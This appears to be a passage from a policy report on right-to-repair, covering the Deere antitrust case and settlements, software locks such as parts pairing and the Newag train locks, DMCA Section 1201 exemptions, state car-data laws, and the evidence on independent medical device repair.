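Judge Iain Johnston rejected that argument in June 2025 and let the case proceed (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He reasoned that even farmers who knew about the restriction might not have known how often they would need the dealer's tool, how far away the dealer would be or how much extra they would pay for parts. This seems right, because if Deere itself would need engineers to work out which fault codes required a dealer, a farmer could hardly do it before buying.

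Deere also argued that it could not monopolise a repair market in which its dealers, not Deere, did the work. Johnston replied that the test is whether a company has the power to control prices or exclude competitors. According to the FTC, Deere had that power because it decided who received the tool. Third, Deere argued that companies are generally free to choose whom they deal with. Johnston noted that this freedom does not extend to companies that act to create or maintain a monopoly, and said that he could not yet judge Deere's purpose.

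The ruling was a limited win for the FTC. Johnston had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and he warned that the FTC and the states would probably need to refine their theories later. He also doubted that the Kodak test fit the case. Kodak concerned a company without power in the equipment market, but the FTC alleges that Deere dominates the sale of large tractors and combines. Better information may not help buyers much when a manufacturer is dominant, because even a farmer who had calculated the lifecycle cost exactly might have had no good alternative, especially if, as Musharbash and colleagues claim, Deere's competitors restrict repairs in the same way.

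The case never went to trial. In July 2026 Deere agreed to give farmers and independent shops the same repair resources as its dealers, according to Reuters' *Deere settles lawsuit by US FTC, states over equipment repair restrictions* (2026).

### What became of the voluntary promises

Deere and its industry had promised access to repair tools well before the FTC sued. In 2018, while several states were considering repair laws, two trade associations announced that by 1 January 2021 farmers would be able to get tools for "basic service, maintenance and repairs" through dealers. Deere had already launched the customer tool by then. But the FTC alleges that dealers failed to promote it, apparently because they feared losing service revenue, and Deere did not sell it directly on its website until May 2022.

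In January 2023 Deere signed a memorandum of understanding with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a national farmers' organisation. Deere committed to providing timely access to tools, software and documentation on "fair and reasonable" terms. In return, the Farm Bureau agreed to encourage its state organisations not to promote or support repair laws. Musharbash and colleagues describe the memorandum as non-binding. Deere still did not release the full tool, and the FTC alleges that Deere claimed the memorandum required it to release only the customer version.

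Both promises used words such as "tools" and "basic" without listing the functions farmers would get, so Deere could say it had kept its word while withholding reprogramming. A legal requirement does not necessarily solve this problem. In 2023, Colorado passed a law that required farm equipment manufacturers to provide repair tools and embedded software. The FTC alleges that, as of February 2025, Deere was offering Colorado farmers the same customer tool as farmers everywhere else.

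Deere launched a more capable tool, Operations Center PRO Service, in 2025, after the FTC sued. Owners can use it to diagnose faults and reprogram ECUs, which closes the most serious gap in the older customer tool. Deere says it designed PRO Service to help customers look after their equipment "how and when they want" (statement in Western Ag Network, *Deere Reaches Settlement in Repair Antitrust Case*).

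Owners need a licence for PRO Service and, for some work, an interface kit that connects it to the machine. Deere listed the kit at $1,100 in June 2026, and it was out of stock. Musharbash and colleagues point out that dealers can search Deere's database of solutions from their own software, while farmers have to ask a contact centre which solutions might apply. They add that only dealers working with Deere's engineers appear to have access to an "Engineering Mode", which has some of the most extensive functions for repairing a tractor's electronics. A Deere representative testified that farmers and independent shops will have the same repair capability as dealers. Musharbash and colleagues asked the court to require a function-by-function comparison, which would settle the disagreement.

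Few farmers seem to be using the tool. Boone Ashworth of Wired, quoted in Tsai (2026), *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, reported in September 2026 that PRO Service had about a thousand daily users after a year. By comparison, 1.8 million reprogramming events a year worldwide is roughly 4,900 a day. The comparison is rough, since one person may reprogram several ECUs in a day and many repairs involve no reprogramming. Ashworth noted that Deere has had trouble making customers aware of the service. After years of relying on dealers, some farmers may also lack the skill or the confidence to use it, though nobody has measured this.

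### The class action and its settlement

The farmers who sued in 2022 brought a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position. Johnston let their case proceed in November 2023, and in April 2026 their lawyers asked him to approve a settlement. Deere would pay $99 million plus interest to the more than 200,000 people who had bought repairs for large farm machinery from its dealers since January 2018. For ten years it would also have to provide the digital tools needed for maintenance, diagnosis and repair, on fair and reasonable terms. Deere admits no wrongdoing, according to RFD News' *Deere Settlement Gives Farmers Repair Claim Deadline Window*.

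The farmers' expert, the economist Russell Lamb, estimated that dealers had overcharged them by $190 million to $387.3 million. On that basis, the class's lawyers say the $99 million settlement recovers 26 to 53 per cent of the damages. Caleb Jacobs of The Drive puts the usual recovery at 5 to 15 per cent.

Wilson, a former lead plaintiff, objects to the settlement. Musharbash and colleagues argue on his behalf that a court can triple the damages in a successful antitrust case, which would bring them to between $570 million and $1.162 billion. They subtract up to $51 million in legal fees and expenses, along with smaller costs, from the settlement. This leaves farmers about $48 million, which is between 4.1 and 8.4 per cent of the tripled damages, or about $240 each if 200,000 people claim. These calculations may make the settlement look worse than it is, because farmers would get tripled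 damages only if they won at trial, and each payment grows if fewer people claim.

A stronger objection is that the payment leaves out some of farmers' losses. Lamb's estimate appears to cover only labour, and the payments depend on hours of dealer labour. Farm Action, a campaign group, points out in *John Deere Settlement* (2026) that farmers would also give up their claims over the price of parts. Wilson's loss of nearly $30,000 in crops would not count towards the payment either.

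Wilson also objects to the terms on access. Deere would not have to share a new tool until more than half of its dealer locations had it, so it might never have to share a tool for a regional crop. A company that supplies components to Deere could block access by refusing permission. The agreement also does not appoint an independent expert to decide whether a disputed tool is covered. After Wilson filed his objection, Deere and the class's lawyers agreed that the settlement should cover the same repair resources as Deere's settlement with the FTC. That may answer some of his complaints about scope, but it does not affect the monetary terms.

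Johnston gave the settlement preliminary approval in May 2026 and approved an amended version in August. He found "no obvious reasons to doubt its fairness", according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). Wilson has since challenged the records on which the payments are based. He reviewed the records for his own farm and 12 others in six states, and reported missing invoices, duplicate entries and repairs assigned to farmers who had already sold the machine. *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines* (Martin, 2026) reports that he asked the court to suspend the deadlines and that it scheduled a preliminary hearing for 4 December 2026. Unless the court changes the timetable, farmers have until 31 December to claim, and the final approval hearing is set for 19 January 2027.

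## Software locks and copyright law in electronics, vehicles and trains

Deere kept farmers dependent on its dealers mainly by withholding a finished tool. Other manufacturers add software locks, which block a part, a tool or a whole machine until the manufacturer approves it. US copyright law makes it illegal to bypass many of these locks, even for an owner who only wants to make a repair.

### How the locks work

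Parts pairing, the lock on some of Deere's sensors and valves, can use a cryptographic check between the part and the device:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer stores a secret key on a chip in the part and records the part's identity in the device.
2. When the device starts, it sends the part a random number. The chip combines that number with its key and returns a result that only the right key could produce.
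3. If the result does not match the record, the device's software turns off a function or shows a warning.
4. To register a new part, a technician needs the manufacturer's software and usually an approval from its server.

Simpler versions only compare serial numbers. Either check shows whether the manufacturer has authorised the part, not whether it works. When Apple released the iPhone 13 in 2021, repairers found that replacing the screen disabled Face ID, the phone's face recognition, even if the new screen came from another iPhone 13. To prevent this, they had to use Apple's software or move a tiny chip from the old screen to the new one under a microscope. After complaints, Apple removed the restriction with a software update, so the hardware had never required it. Apple has a better case for pairing the face-recognition sensors, because an attacker might unlock a phone by fitting a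 rigged sensor.

Cars have a different lock, the authenticated gateway, which is a small computer between the car's diagnostic socket and its internal network. Fiat Chrysler began fitting gateways to its 2018 models, after two researchers took control of a Jeep over its mobile connection in 2015 and the company recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A mechanic with an ordinary diagnostic tool can still read fault codes through the gateway, but needs a registered tool that authenticates with a server to clear them or run a calibration.

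The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Fiat Chrysler's version in 2023. It held that carmakers may not require independent garages to register, or to connect their tools to a server the carmaker chooses, unless EU vehicle rules impose those conditions.

US garages have no such ruling to rely on. *'Right to repair' is coming to cars* (Hong, 2026) cites a survey for the Auto Care Association, which represents independent repair businesses. In it, 51 per cent of independent shops said data restrictions made them send up to five vehicles a month to a dealer. "Up to five" could mean one, so the survey shows that the problem is common but not that each shop sends many vehicles away.

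Some functions depend on the vendor's server and stop working when it is shut down. Revolv sold a $300 hub that controlled lights and other devices in the home. Nest, a sister company of Google, bought Revolv in 2014 and shut down its server in May 2016, and the hubs stopped working. No password or spare part could have restored them, because part of their software ran only on the server.

Owners of the Fisker Ocean, an electric car, did better when its maker went bankrupt in 2024. According to Hong, they formed an association, had independent experts work out how the car's software functioned, and negotiated access to Fisker's systems during the bankruptcy. The association now lists 19 US workshops that can service the car. This took money, expertise and a bankruptcy process in which the owners could bargain.

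### The Newag trains

In 2022 an independent Polish workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), serviced several Impuls trains and then could not get them to start. The manufacturer, Newag, told the trains' owner that SPS had broken them. According to iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*, two more trains that SPS had not touched then locked up with the same symptoms while waiting to go there. RAILTARGET reports that Newag blamed a "safety system" that did not appear in the trains' 20,000 pages of documentation.

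SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers. They copied the software from the trains' control computers and decompiled it, which means turning machine code back into something a person can follow. They reported that the software contained deliberate locks with several triggers:

- **Standing still:** The first version locked a train after 10 days without running, and a later one after 21.
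- **Location:** Some versions compared the train's GPS position with areas around independent workshops. One batch of trains shut down when passing through the station at Mińsk Mazowiecki, leaving passengers stranded.
- **Date:** One train locked itself every year on 21 November and 21 December and unlocked on the first of the following month. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021.
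- **Distance:** Some trains locked after travelling 1 million kilometres, according to Rolling Stock World's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*.
- **Parts:** Some trains would not run if certain replacement parts lacked a serial number that the manufacturer had approved, according to Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts*. This was a form of parts pairing.

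Poland's computer emergency response team found the analysis trustworthy, as Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, reports.

The researchers unlocked trains by changing values in the memory that holds settings. They did not alter the program itself, because the trains would then have needed new certification to carry passengers legally. For that reason, they did not repair the train with the date lock. Another operator, Koleje Mazowieckie, got around the location lock by disconnecting the GPS receiver. Newag demanded that operators stop using the trains the researchers had unlocked, according to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked*.

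Newag denies installing any locks. In its white paper, *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), it calls the accusation an absurdity and a lie. It says it had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5 per cent of its business and its reputation depends on reliable trains. Michał Kowalczyk of Dragon Sector told iFixit that Newag charged around €25,000 for each unlocking. A company may want to protect even a small share of its business, but a motive would not prove who wrote the code.

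The two trains that never reached SPS provide better evidence. Newag got them running again without explaining what it had done. When Dragon Sector examined them later, the limit had changed from 10 days to 21, which suggests that the lock was updated while Newag had the trains. This account comes from people Newag is suing, so a court needs to test it. Newag has suggested that competitors or the researchers tampered with the software, but it states in its own copyright claim that Dragon Sector's work did not involve installing modified software.

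Newag is suing SPS and the three researchers in two courts. In Warsaw, it is seeking 6.45 million złoty for copyright infringement and unfair competition. In Gdańsk, it is seeking 5.1 million złoty for unfair competition and infringement of its personal rights, which in Polish law include a company's good name. The claims total more than $3 million. The Warsaw hearings began in August 2024, and the judge refused Newag's request to hold them in private. No judgment in either suit has become public. Polish prosecutors and the competition authority have also begun looking into the matter.

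The copyright claim depends partly on *Top System*, a 2021 EU judgment. The Court of Justice held that a lawful buyer of a program may decompile it to correct errors, including by disabling a function that stops the program from working properly. Newag argues that the researchers had no need to decompile the software because they changed only a stored value and so corrected no error in it. Woźniak replies that nobody could have known which value to change without first understanding the program. This seems right, because on Newag's reading an engineer who decompiled a program to find a fault would have acted lawfully only if the fault turned out to be in the code, which the engineer could not know beforehand.

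### Section 1201 and its exemptions

The US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998 to protect films, music and other works from digital piracy. Section 1201 of the act prohibits bypassing a technical measure, such as a password or encryption, that controls access to a copyrighted work. Computer programs are copyrighted works, so the ban extends to the software inside a phone, a tractor or a hospital scanner. Kerwin (2026) points out in *US Copyright Office now accepting petitions for DMCA exemptions* that the ban applies even when the intended use is lawful. An owner who has the right to repair a machine may therefore still break the law by bypassing its password. Deliberate violations for profit can bring a fine of up to $500,000 and up to five years in prison for a first offence.

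Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular kinds of work from the ban. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, first collects evidence and makes a recommendation. Supporters of an exemption have to show that the ban is more likely than not to hamper lawful uses over the next three years. An exemption lapses after three years unless the Librarian renews it, so a business that depends on one can't count on having it for longer.

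An exemption also covers only the act of bypassing. Section 1201 prohibits making or distributing tools designed mainly to bypass locks, and the Librarian has no power to lift that prohibition. A technician who may legally bypass a lock might therefore have to write the program herself, which few operators can do, because nobody may sell it to her. An exemption does not require the manufacturer to provide a manual, a fault-code list or a password either, so it is much weaker than an access mandate.

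An exemption helps even less when the software runs on someone else's computers. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused to exempt research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over their online platforms, which an exemption would not change. An operator whose AI model runs on the vendor's server has much the same problem, because there is little on the operator's premises to unlock.

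### The ruling on medical device repair

The Librarian first exempted the repair of medical devices in 2021, at the request of independent service companies, and renewed the exemption in 2024. Two trade associations of manufacturers sued. On 1 September 2026, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the exemption in *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026). Law.co reproduces the ruling in full.

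The dispute turned on fair use, the rule that lets people use a copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances. The court reviewed the Librarian's answers to the four questions that US law asks:

- **What is the purpose of the use?** The software exists to operate the device, while a repairer uses it to make a broken device work again. The court accepted that this was a new purpose. It also reasoned that repair companies charge for labour and expertise and do not sell the software.
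- **What kind of work is it?** Both sides agreed that the software is functional, which gives it weaker protection than a novel or a film.
- **How much does the repairer use?** Copying a whole program can be fair if the purpose requires it, and the Librarian had given this question little weight.
- **Does the use harm the market for the work?** Manufacturers may lose repair income, but the court looked for harm to the market for the software and found no evidence of it. One of the associations had itself told the Copyright Office that the software had no independent market.

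The manufacturers' best argument was that they license separate repair software, which a rival repairer would be using for its original purpose. The court rejected it because the associations had given the Copyright Office no evidence that this separate software existed. The court was also reviewing whether the Librarian's decision was reasonable on the evidence, not deciding an infringement claim against a particular repairer. The ruling therefore leaves open whether unlicensed use of dedicated service software, which operators of locked machines often need, would be fair.

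Manufacturers may soon have another chance to supply the evidence. In October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office announced in *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) that the Register would recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for medical device repair. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Opponents had raised meaningful objections to the medical device exemption, so the Office will treat it as a new request, and independent service companies had to start proving their case again within two months of winning in court. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence and opponents have until 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March.

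### The Massachusetts law and remote attacks

Operators would have less need to bypass locks if manufacturers had to open them. In 2020, Massachusetts voters approved a law requiring this for cars. Independent garages in the state could already get repair information through the diagnostic socket, but newer cars also send data wirelessly to the manufacturer, which is known as telematics. From the 2022 model year, the law requires cars with telematics to have a standardised open data platform. *Access to Motor Vehicle Software and Data* (2024), by the Congressional Research Service, explains that owners and independent garages would use the platform through a mobile app, without prior authorisation from the manufacturer. They could also send commands to the car when a repair required it.

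Carmakers sued, claiming that the law conflicted with federal laws, including those on vehicle safety and copyright. Their main practical objection was cybersecurity. An attacker might also use the channel that lets a garage send commands to a car over the internet, and a standardised channel could expose many cars at once.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, sided with the carmakers in June 2023. It told manufacturers not to comply with the law, warning that an attacker could use open remote access to make several vehicles behave dangerously at once. Two months later it softened its position in a letter to the state, which said that it "strongly supports the right to repair" and accepted that carmakers could comply by giving access over a short-range wireless link such as Bluetooth. It still urged vigilance wherever outsiders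 could send commands to a vehicle.

That compromise deals with the most serious part of the objection. An attacker who has to stand beside each car cannot easily attack thousands at once, and a mechanic is normally beside the car anyway. The compromise is less useful to someone who must diagnose faults remotely, such as the manager of a scattered fleet.

The case went to trial in 2021, but the federal district court did not rule until February 2025, when Judge Denise Casper decided against the carmakers. They appealed. While the case was pending, Subaru and Kia switched off telematics services in new cars sold in Massachusetts so that the platform requirement would not apply. This left buyers without features such as remote starting and did not give garages any more data.

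### Who should issue the credentials

The security objection conflates whether a car should check who is connecting to it with who should decide which people pass the check. A gateway can check a credential from an independent body just as well as one from the carmaker. The Massachusetts law already lets carmakers require authorisation for the diagnostic socket if the system is the same for all makes and an unaffiliated body runs it.

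Under the Maine Legislature's *Right to repair* (2023), which voters approved that year, the state's attorney general designates that body, an independent entity that carmakers do not control. Its members represent carmakers, dealers, independent repairers, and makers and sellers of replacement parts. The entity adopts security standards, arranges the certification of organisations and manages secure access to vehicle data. A garage gets access only with the owner's authorisation, and only while the repair lasts or for a period the owner agrees to. With that access, it can also send commands to the vehicle if the repair requires them.

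The statute has stricter rules for information that could help a thief. Carmakers may withhold from general release the information needed to reset an immobiliser, the device that stops a car from starting without its key. If they do, they must provide it through a secure system, such as the one run by the National Automotive Service Task Force, an industry body that vets locksmiths and technicians. Access can therefore be more restricted for more dangerous functions without the carmaker alone deciding who gets it.

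Independent authentication has its own risks. Someone who stole the entity's credentials might gain access to cars of every make, rather than only one company's cars. The arrangement also depends on the state setting up the entity in time. In January 2025 carmakers sued Maine, arguing that they could not comply with the law because the entity did not yet exist.

### Trade secrets and the evidence for restrictions

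Carmakers also object that outside access to their software would violate their intellectual property rights. The strength of this objection depends on what repairers receive, and mechanics, like Deere's dealers, can usually work without the source code. Some diagnostic information may still be confidential, but manufacturers already share it with dealers under contract and could bind independent repairers to similar terms. Maine's statute partly takes this approach for older cars, requiring carmakers to give diagnostic information to toolmakers with whom they have suitable licensing or confidentiality agreements.

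The FTC's 2021 report to Congress, *Nixing the Fix*, examined manufacturers' reasons for restricting repair. The agency had asked manufacturers, repairers and researchers for evidence, and concluded that there was "scant evidence" for the manufacturers' justifications. It accepted that manufacturers' intellectual property rights can impede repair, but found that in many cases they did not seem to be an insurmountable obstacle. It also found no empirical evidence that independent shops were more or less likely than authorised ones to compromise or misuse customers' data.

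This last finding weakens the claim that authorised repairers are safer than others, but it does not show that the two groups are equally safe, because nobody had supplied the data to compare them. It also has little bearing on NHTSA's warning that a stranger could take control of many cars remotely, because the FTC was asking whether a repairer might misuse a customer's data.

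## Medical devices and the safety case for restricting access

Manufacturers have a stronger case for restricting repair in hospitals than on farms, because a badly repaired ventilator or scanner can injure a patient. Delayed repairs can also harm patients by leaving machines out of use. Hospital technicians have answered surveys about these delays, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has searched its records for evidence of harm from bad repairs.

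### How a hospital technician services a ventilator

Hospitals use their own technicians, known as biomeds, as well as independent service companies and the manufacturers' staff. A modern ventilator needs servicing every six months or 2,000 hours of use, according to Hawryluk (2020), in *Ventilators are in short supply*. Repairing one that has broken down takes roughly five steps. Proctor and O'Reilly (2020), in *Hospital Repair Restrictions*, describe how manufacturers can block the first four:

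1. The technician reads the error log and runs diagnostic tests. Some machines require a service key, which is a password, dongle or licence file that unlocks the maintenance functions.
2. She looks up the fault in the service manual. Some manufacturers refuse to supply it, or supply it only with a current service contract.
3. She fits a new part. Some manufacturers will not sell certain parts unless their own technician installs them.
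4. She calibrates the machine, which may take software that only the manufacturer has. Hannes Rudolph, who refurbished broken ventilators for hospitals in New York and New Jersey, replaced parts in Dräger machines but lacked the software to finish the job.
5. She tests the machine against its specifications before a patient uses it.

The copyright exemption for medical device repair does not oblige manufacturers to supply keys, manuals or software.

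Manufacturers also control who can learn to service their devices. GE gave service information for its ventilators only to people who had completed a four-day in-person course. One biomed told Proctor and O'Reilly that a maintenance course cost $28,000, for a device that cost about $35,000. Another said a ventilator manufacturer made technicians recertify every two years. Deere mainly withheld tools and information, but medical manufacturers can also withhold hands-on training.

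Barbara Maguire, who oversees more than 80,000 devices for a Pennsylvania hospital group, said that some manufacturers cooperated readily but that a growing number had restricted access. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires them to keep a library of manuals for their equipment, so a hospital can be required to have a manual that the manufacturer will not provide.

### Ventilators in 2020

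When COVID-19 patients filled hospitals in the spring of 2020, nearly every ventilator in the worst-hit areas was in constant use. Technicians told Hawryluk that manufacturers were scheduling service calls at least one to two weeks ahead. One manufacturer had two technicians for the whole of Colorado, which was enough for routine maintenance but not for a surge. Some hospitals also barred outside technicians to limit infection, and some manufacturers stopped sending them.

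Nader Hammoud, who manages biomedical technicians at a California hospital, said he had been called in at night for devices that doctors needed within an hour or two to keep a patient alive. A support contract can meet that deadline only if someone is always nearby. In 2020, manufacturers' support became less reliable because every hospital needed help at the same time. Three technicians at Maguire's hospitals who had already trained on ventilators got 50 stored machines working over a weekend.

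Manufacturers made some concessions. GE waived its course requirement, and Medtronic published the schematics of an older ventilator to help other companies build more. Technicians still had trouble getting manuals for Medtronic's best model. Medtronic answered that it gave hospitals basic troubleshooting manuals on request and that fewer than 10 had asked. AdvaMed, the manufacturers' trade association, said there was no evidence of a shortage of manufacturer-trained technicians.

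Hospitals faced constraints besides access. Jean Roberts, a biomed at the University of Vermont Medical Center, struggled to get spare parts, and three of the four ventilator models the state could order were new to his hospital. He refused to pass service manuals or codes to strangers on online forums because he thought a crisis was the wrong time to start learning maintenance. A manual released in an emergency is most useful to people who already service similar machines.

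Wang (2026) told Vermont legislators that most manufacturers shared service material during COVID-19 and earlier emergencies, and that many then withdrew it. He spent more than 30 years with independent service companies and sits on the board of a repair advocacy group. The temporary sharing suggests that manufacturers thought outside repair was safer than no repair, but it does not show that they thought it was as safe as their own.

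### Two surveys of technicians

The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), whose repair campaign Proctor leads, surveyed 222 biomeds and other repair professionals in 2020, recruiting them through professional associations. Of those who worked with ventilators, 29 per cent had some they could not use because they lacked parts and service information, and 24 per cent said a manufacturer had denied them ventilator repair information since March.

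PIRG repeated the survey with 107 respondents for a March 2026 report. Seventy-nine per cent said manufacturers denied them service information for critical equipment at least "somewhat frequently", up from 64 per cent in 2020, according to Proctor in TechNation (2026). About 83 per cent said waiting for repair materials increased downtime at least somewhat frequently, and 70 per cent said restrictions on diagnostic tools commonly delayed patient care. Technicians who served rural hospitals reported more delays. In *HTM survey links medical device repair restrictions with care delays*, Iversen (2026) attributes the difference partly to smaller teams and longer waits for manufacturers.

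The respondents chose to take part, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer. For the second survey, PIRG invited readers of TechNation to fill in an online form and share it with others. Arnett reported when the survey opened that PIRG said it would use the findings to educate policymakers, so respondents knew their answers might help to change the law. With random samples, the rise from 64 to 79 per cent would be hard to put down to chance. Neither sample was random, though, so the rise may reflect a difference in the kinds of people who answered.

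The Digital Right to Repair Coalition's *Support for H. 160* (2026) quotes the question behind the 83 per cent figure, which was how often "waiting for repair materials such as parts, service keys, and service manuals" increased downtime. A technician who had waited for an ordinary part on back order could truthfully answer "somewhat frequently", even if the manufacturer had not refused to supply anything. The 70 per cent figure is more relevant because it comes from a question about restrictions.

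The surveys are good evidence that manufacturers withhold keys, manuals and diagnostics from many hospitals. Vermont's hospital association describes the same practices in *Testimony* (Green, 2026). The surveys do not show how much downtime the restrictions cause or how many patients they harm.

### The manufacturers' case

AdvaMed first argues that the law treats servicers unequally. A manufacturer that services its own devices must follow FDA rules on training, replacement parts and record-keeping, and must report injuries. An independent company has none of these obligations. If its repair injures someone, the FDA may never receive a report, and the next technician may not know what the company changed. This is AdvaMed's best argument, because it means a low count of reported injuries does not prove that independent repair is safe.

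The association also argues that small errors can do great harm. For some devices, a deviation of less than a thousandth of an inch can make a repair dangerous, and servicing some takes more than 90 custom-made tools. AdvaMed's *The Right Way to Repair* (2022) warns of missed diagnoses, misdirected treatment, electric shocks and exposure to radiation. Calibration errors are especially worrying because a scanner that is out of calibration may go on producing images that look normal, whereas a farmer can usually tell when a combine is running badly.

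A manual doesn't replace training, AdvaMed adds, and a technician's knowledge of an older model can soon go out of date. In a hearing transcribed by Golden Dome VT (2026), Justin Leventhal of the American Consumer Institute, a research group that favours free markets, told Vermont legislators that manufacturers have a reason to check that the technicians they authorise are competent, because they remain liable for those technicians' repairs. On this argument, a law that gives everyone access removes that check and may not replace it.

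Proctor replied at the same hearing that patients are most likely to sue the hospital, so the hospital has the strongest incentive to choose good technicians. He also knew technicians who worked for a manufacturer from Monday to Wednesday and counted as qualified only on those days, though their skills were the same on Thursday and Friday. His reply shows that authorisation can be a poor measure of competence, but it doesn't answer Leventhal's point that an access law should set some standard.

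The FDA accepts that outside servicers often need privileged access and that this creates particular cybersecurity risks. It notes that servicers can also reduce risk by checking that security updates are installed.

To show actual harm, AdvaMed cites more than 4,300 incident reports that the FDA linked to independent servicers, including reports of 40 deaths and 294 serious injuries.

### What the FDA could and could not conclude

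Those figures come from the FDA's *Report on the Quality, Safety, and Effectiveness of Servicing of Medical Devices* (2018), which Congress had ordered the year before. The agency examined several kinds of evidence, including an analysis by ECRI (2018), an independent health research organisation.

| Evidence | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, 1992 to 2017 | 4,301 mentioned a repair by an independent servicer | No count for manufacturers or hospitals |
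| ECRI's search of incident reports, 2006 to 2015 | 86 of 2.1 million concerned servicing, by anyone | Hospitals and others under-report incidents |
| Complaints to the FDA since 2009 | 40 alleged inadequate servicing: 29 by manufacturers, 10 by independents, 1 by a user | Small numbers; some were about refusals to supply manuals or parts |
| Published research | 1 relevant study among 502 articles | It did not say who had done the repairs |

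The FDA could establish that servicing had caused or contributed to only three of the 40 deaths. Two were field engineers who died while working on scanners, and the third death followed the incorrect reinstallation of a rail for lifting patients. A fourth person, a patient, died when a camera fell from an altered imaging system that lacked FDA clearance. The reports held too little information to establish what caused the remaining deaths and the serious injuries.

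Manufacturers filed 4,240 of the 4,301 reports, so nearly all the descriptions came from one side. This may reflect their legal duty to report rather than an effort to target competitors. More importantly, the FDA did not count incidents after manufacturers' own repairs or how many repairs anyone carried out, and without those figures nobody can calculate whether independent repair is more dangerous.

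The FDA concluded that there was too little evidence to tell whether there was a widespread problem that would justify new rules. It added that many manufacturers and independent companies did safe, high-quality work and that the health system needed both.

Both sides have since overstated the evidence. AdvaMed's letter to Vermont legislators (Kozyckyj, 2025) attributes the incidents to "unauthorized" providers, but the FDA's definition of an independent servicer does not depend on authorisation. Proctor, quoted by Munsey, says that the FDA found no difference in outcomes between manufacturers and independent servicers, but the FDA had too little data to tell whether there was one.

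The FDA also found that most allegations of harm from bad servicing were about remanufacturing. Servicing returns a device to the manufacturer's specifications and its original use. Remanufacturing significantly changes its performance, safety specifications or intended use, and the FDA regulates companies that do this as manufacturers. For example, resetting a ventilator's alarm limits to their factory values is servicing, while altering its software so that it can exceed the maximum approved pressure would be remanufacturing. An operator who reconfigures a system could be servicing it or remanufacturing it.

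This distinction weakens the case for withholding manuals, since a manual tells a technician what the specifications are. Wang argues that most remanufacturing probably happens because servicers who want to help a hospital don't have the specifications. If he is right, restricting access causes some of the harm that manufacturers cite to justify it. He offers no data, and some companies may alter devices deliberately to save money.

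### Why the voluntary forum stalled

The FDA proposed a forum instead of new rules, so that manufacturers, hospitals and independent servicers could work out their differences. RAPS (2018) reported that AdvaMed called the decision not to regulate independent servicers disappointing. AdvaMed joined the forum anyway but left in May 2020, as did the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance (MITA), which represents makers of imaging equipment.

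*AdvaMed and MITA exit collaboration with non-OEM service stakeholders* (Iversen, 2020) reports why both organisations left. AdvaMed said the group had made too little progress, even on basic organisation. MITA blamed differing opinions and the demands of the pandemic. David Francoeur, a member from an independent service company, said AdvaMed had misunderstood the group's purpose, because it spoke of making third-party servicing safer when the FDA had meant all servicing. J. Scot Mackeil, a hospital technician in Massachusetts, later told Vermont legislators in *H.160 — Medical Equipment Right to Repair* that hospitals and independent companies had taken part productively while many manufacturers disengaged.

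G. Wayne Moore, whose company makes test equipment and repairs ultrasound probes for others, blamed neither side. He told 24×7 Magazine that after more than a year the forum had not agreed on even a basic framework for how it should work, and that manufacturers might return if the FDA took the lead. His explanation fits both accounts. Neither side lost anything if the talks failed, because manufacturers already held the manuals and keys that the others wanted, and independent companies already worked without the regulation that manufacturers wanted for them. The FDA set no deadline or penalty that would have given either side something to lose.

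### State laws, wheelchairs and Vermont's H.160

New York, Minnesota, Colorado and Oregon have passed broad repair laws for electronics, and all four exempt most medical devices. AdvaMed says legislators recognised the danger to patients. The Digital Right to Repair Coalition, which helped start New York's effort in 2015, says the bill left out medical equipment because the state's hospital association did not care to endorse it. According to Mackeil, Massachusetts legislators removed medical equipment from a bill after intense lobbying. The exemptions are therefore weak evidence that anyone has weighed the safety risks.

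Powered wheelchairs are the main exception. Colorado passed a repair law for them in 2022, Bode (2026) notes, and Wang lists similar laws in California, Nevada, Oregon and Washington. The FDA puts powered wheelchairs in the same risk class as hospital infusion pumps, so its classification cannot explain why states treat the two differently. A more likely reason is that the harm from a delayed wheelchair repair is easy to see, whereas a patient whose scan is late may never learn that the cause was a restriction on repairing the scanner. PIRG's *How to curb health care costs* describes repair delays of weeks or even months as common, and a person whose wheelchair is broken may be unable to leave home.

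Vermont considered going much further. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to creating a right to repair for medical devices* (2025), known as H.160, would have been the first state law to cover all medical devices that need servicing. 24×7 Magazine describes its main terms:

- Manufacturers would provide documentation free of charge, except for the cost of printed copies.
- They would also provide tools free of charge, including software and service keys, and the tools would have to work without the manufacturer's authorisation or an internet connection.
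- Parts would cost no more than authorised repairers paid, and hospitals and independent companies could get equivalent training.
- Manufacturers could use a secure system to release whatever was needed to reset security locks. They would not have to reveal trade secrets and would not be liable for damage caused by others' repairs.

The terms on parts and training amount to a parity rule, under which the vendor must give operators whatever it gives its own authorised technicians. The requirement that tools work offline would have protected hospitals from a server failure or a manufacturer's refusal, but it would also have made it harder to cut off someone who misused a key.

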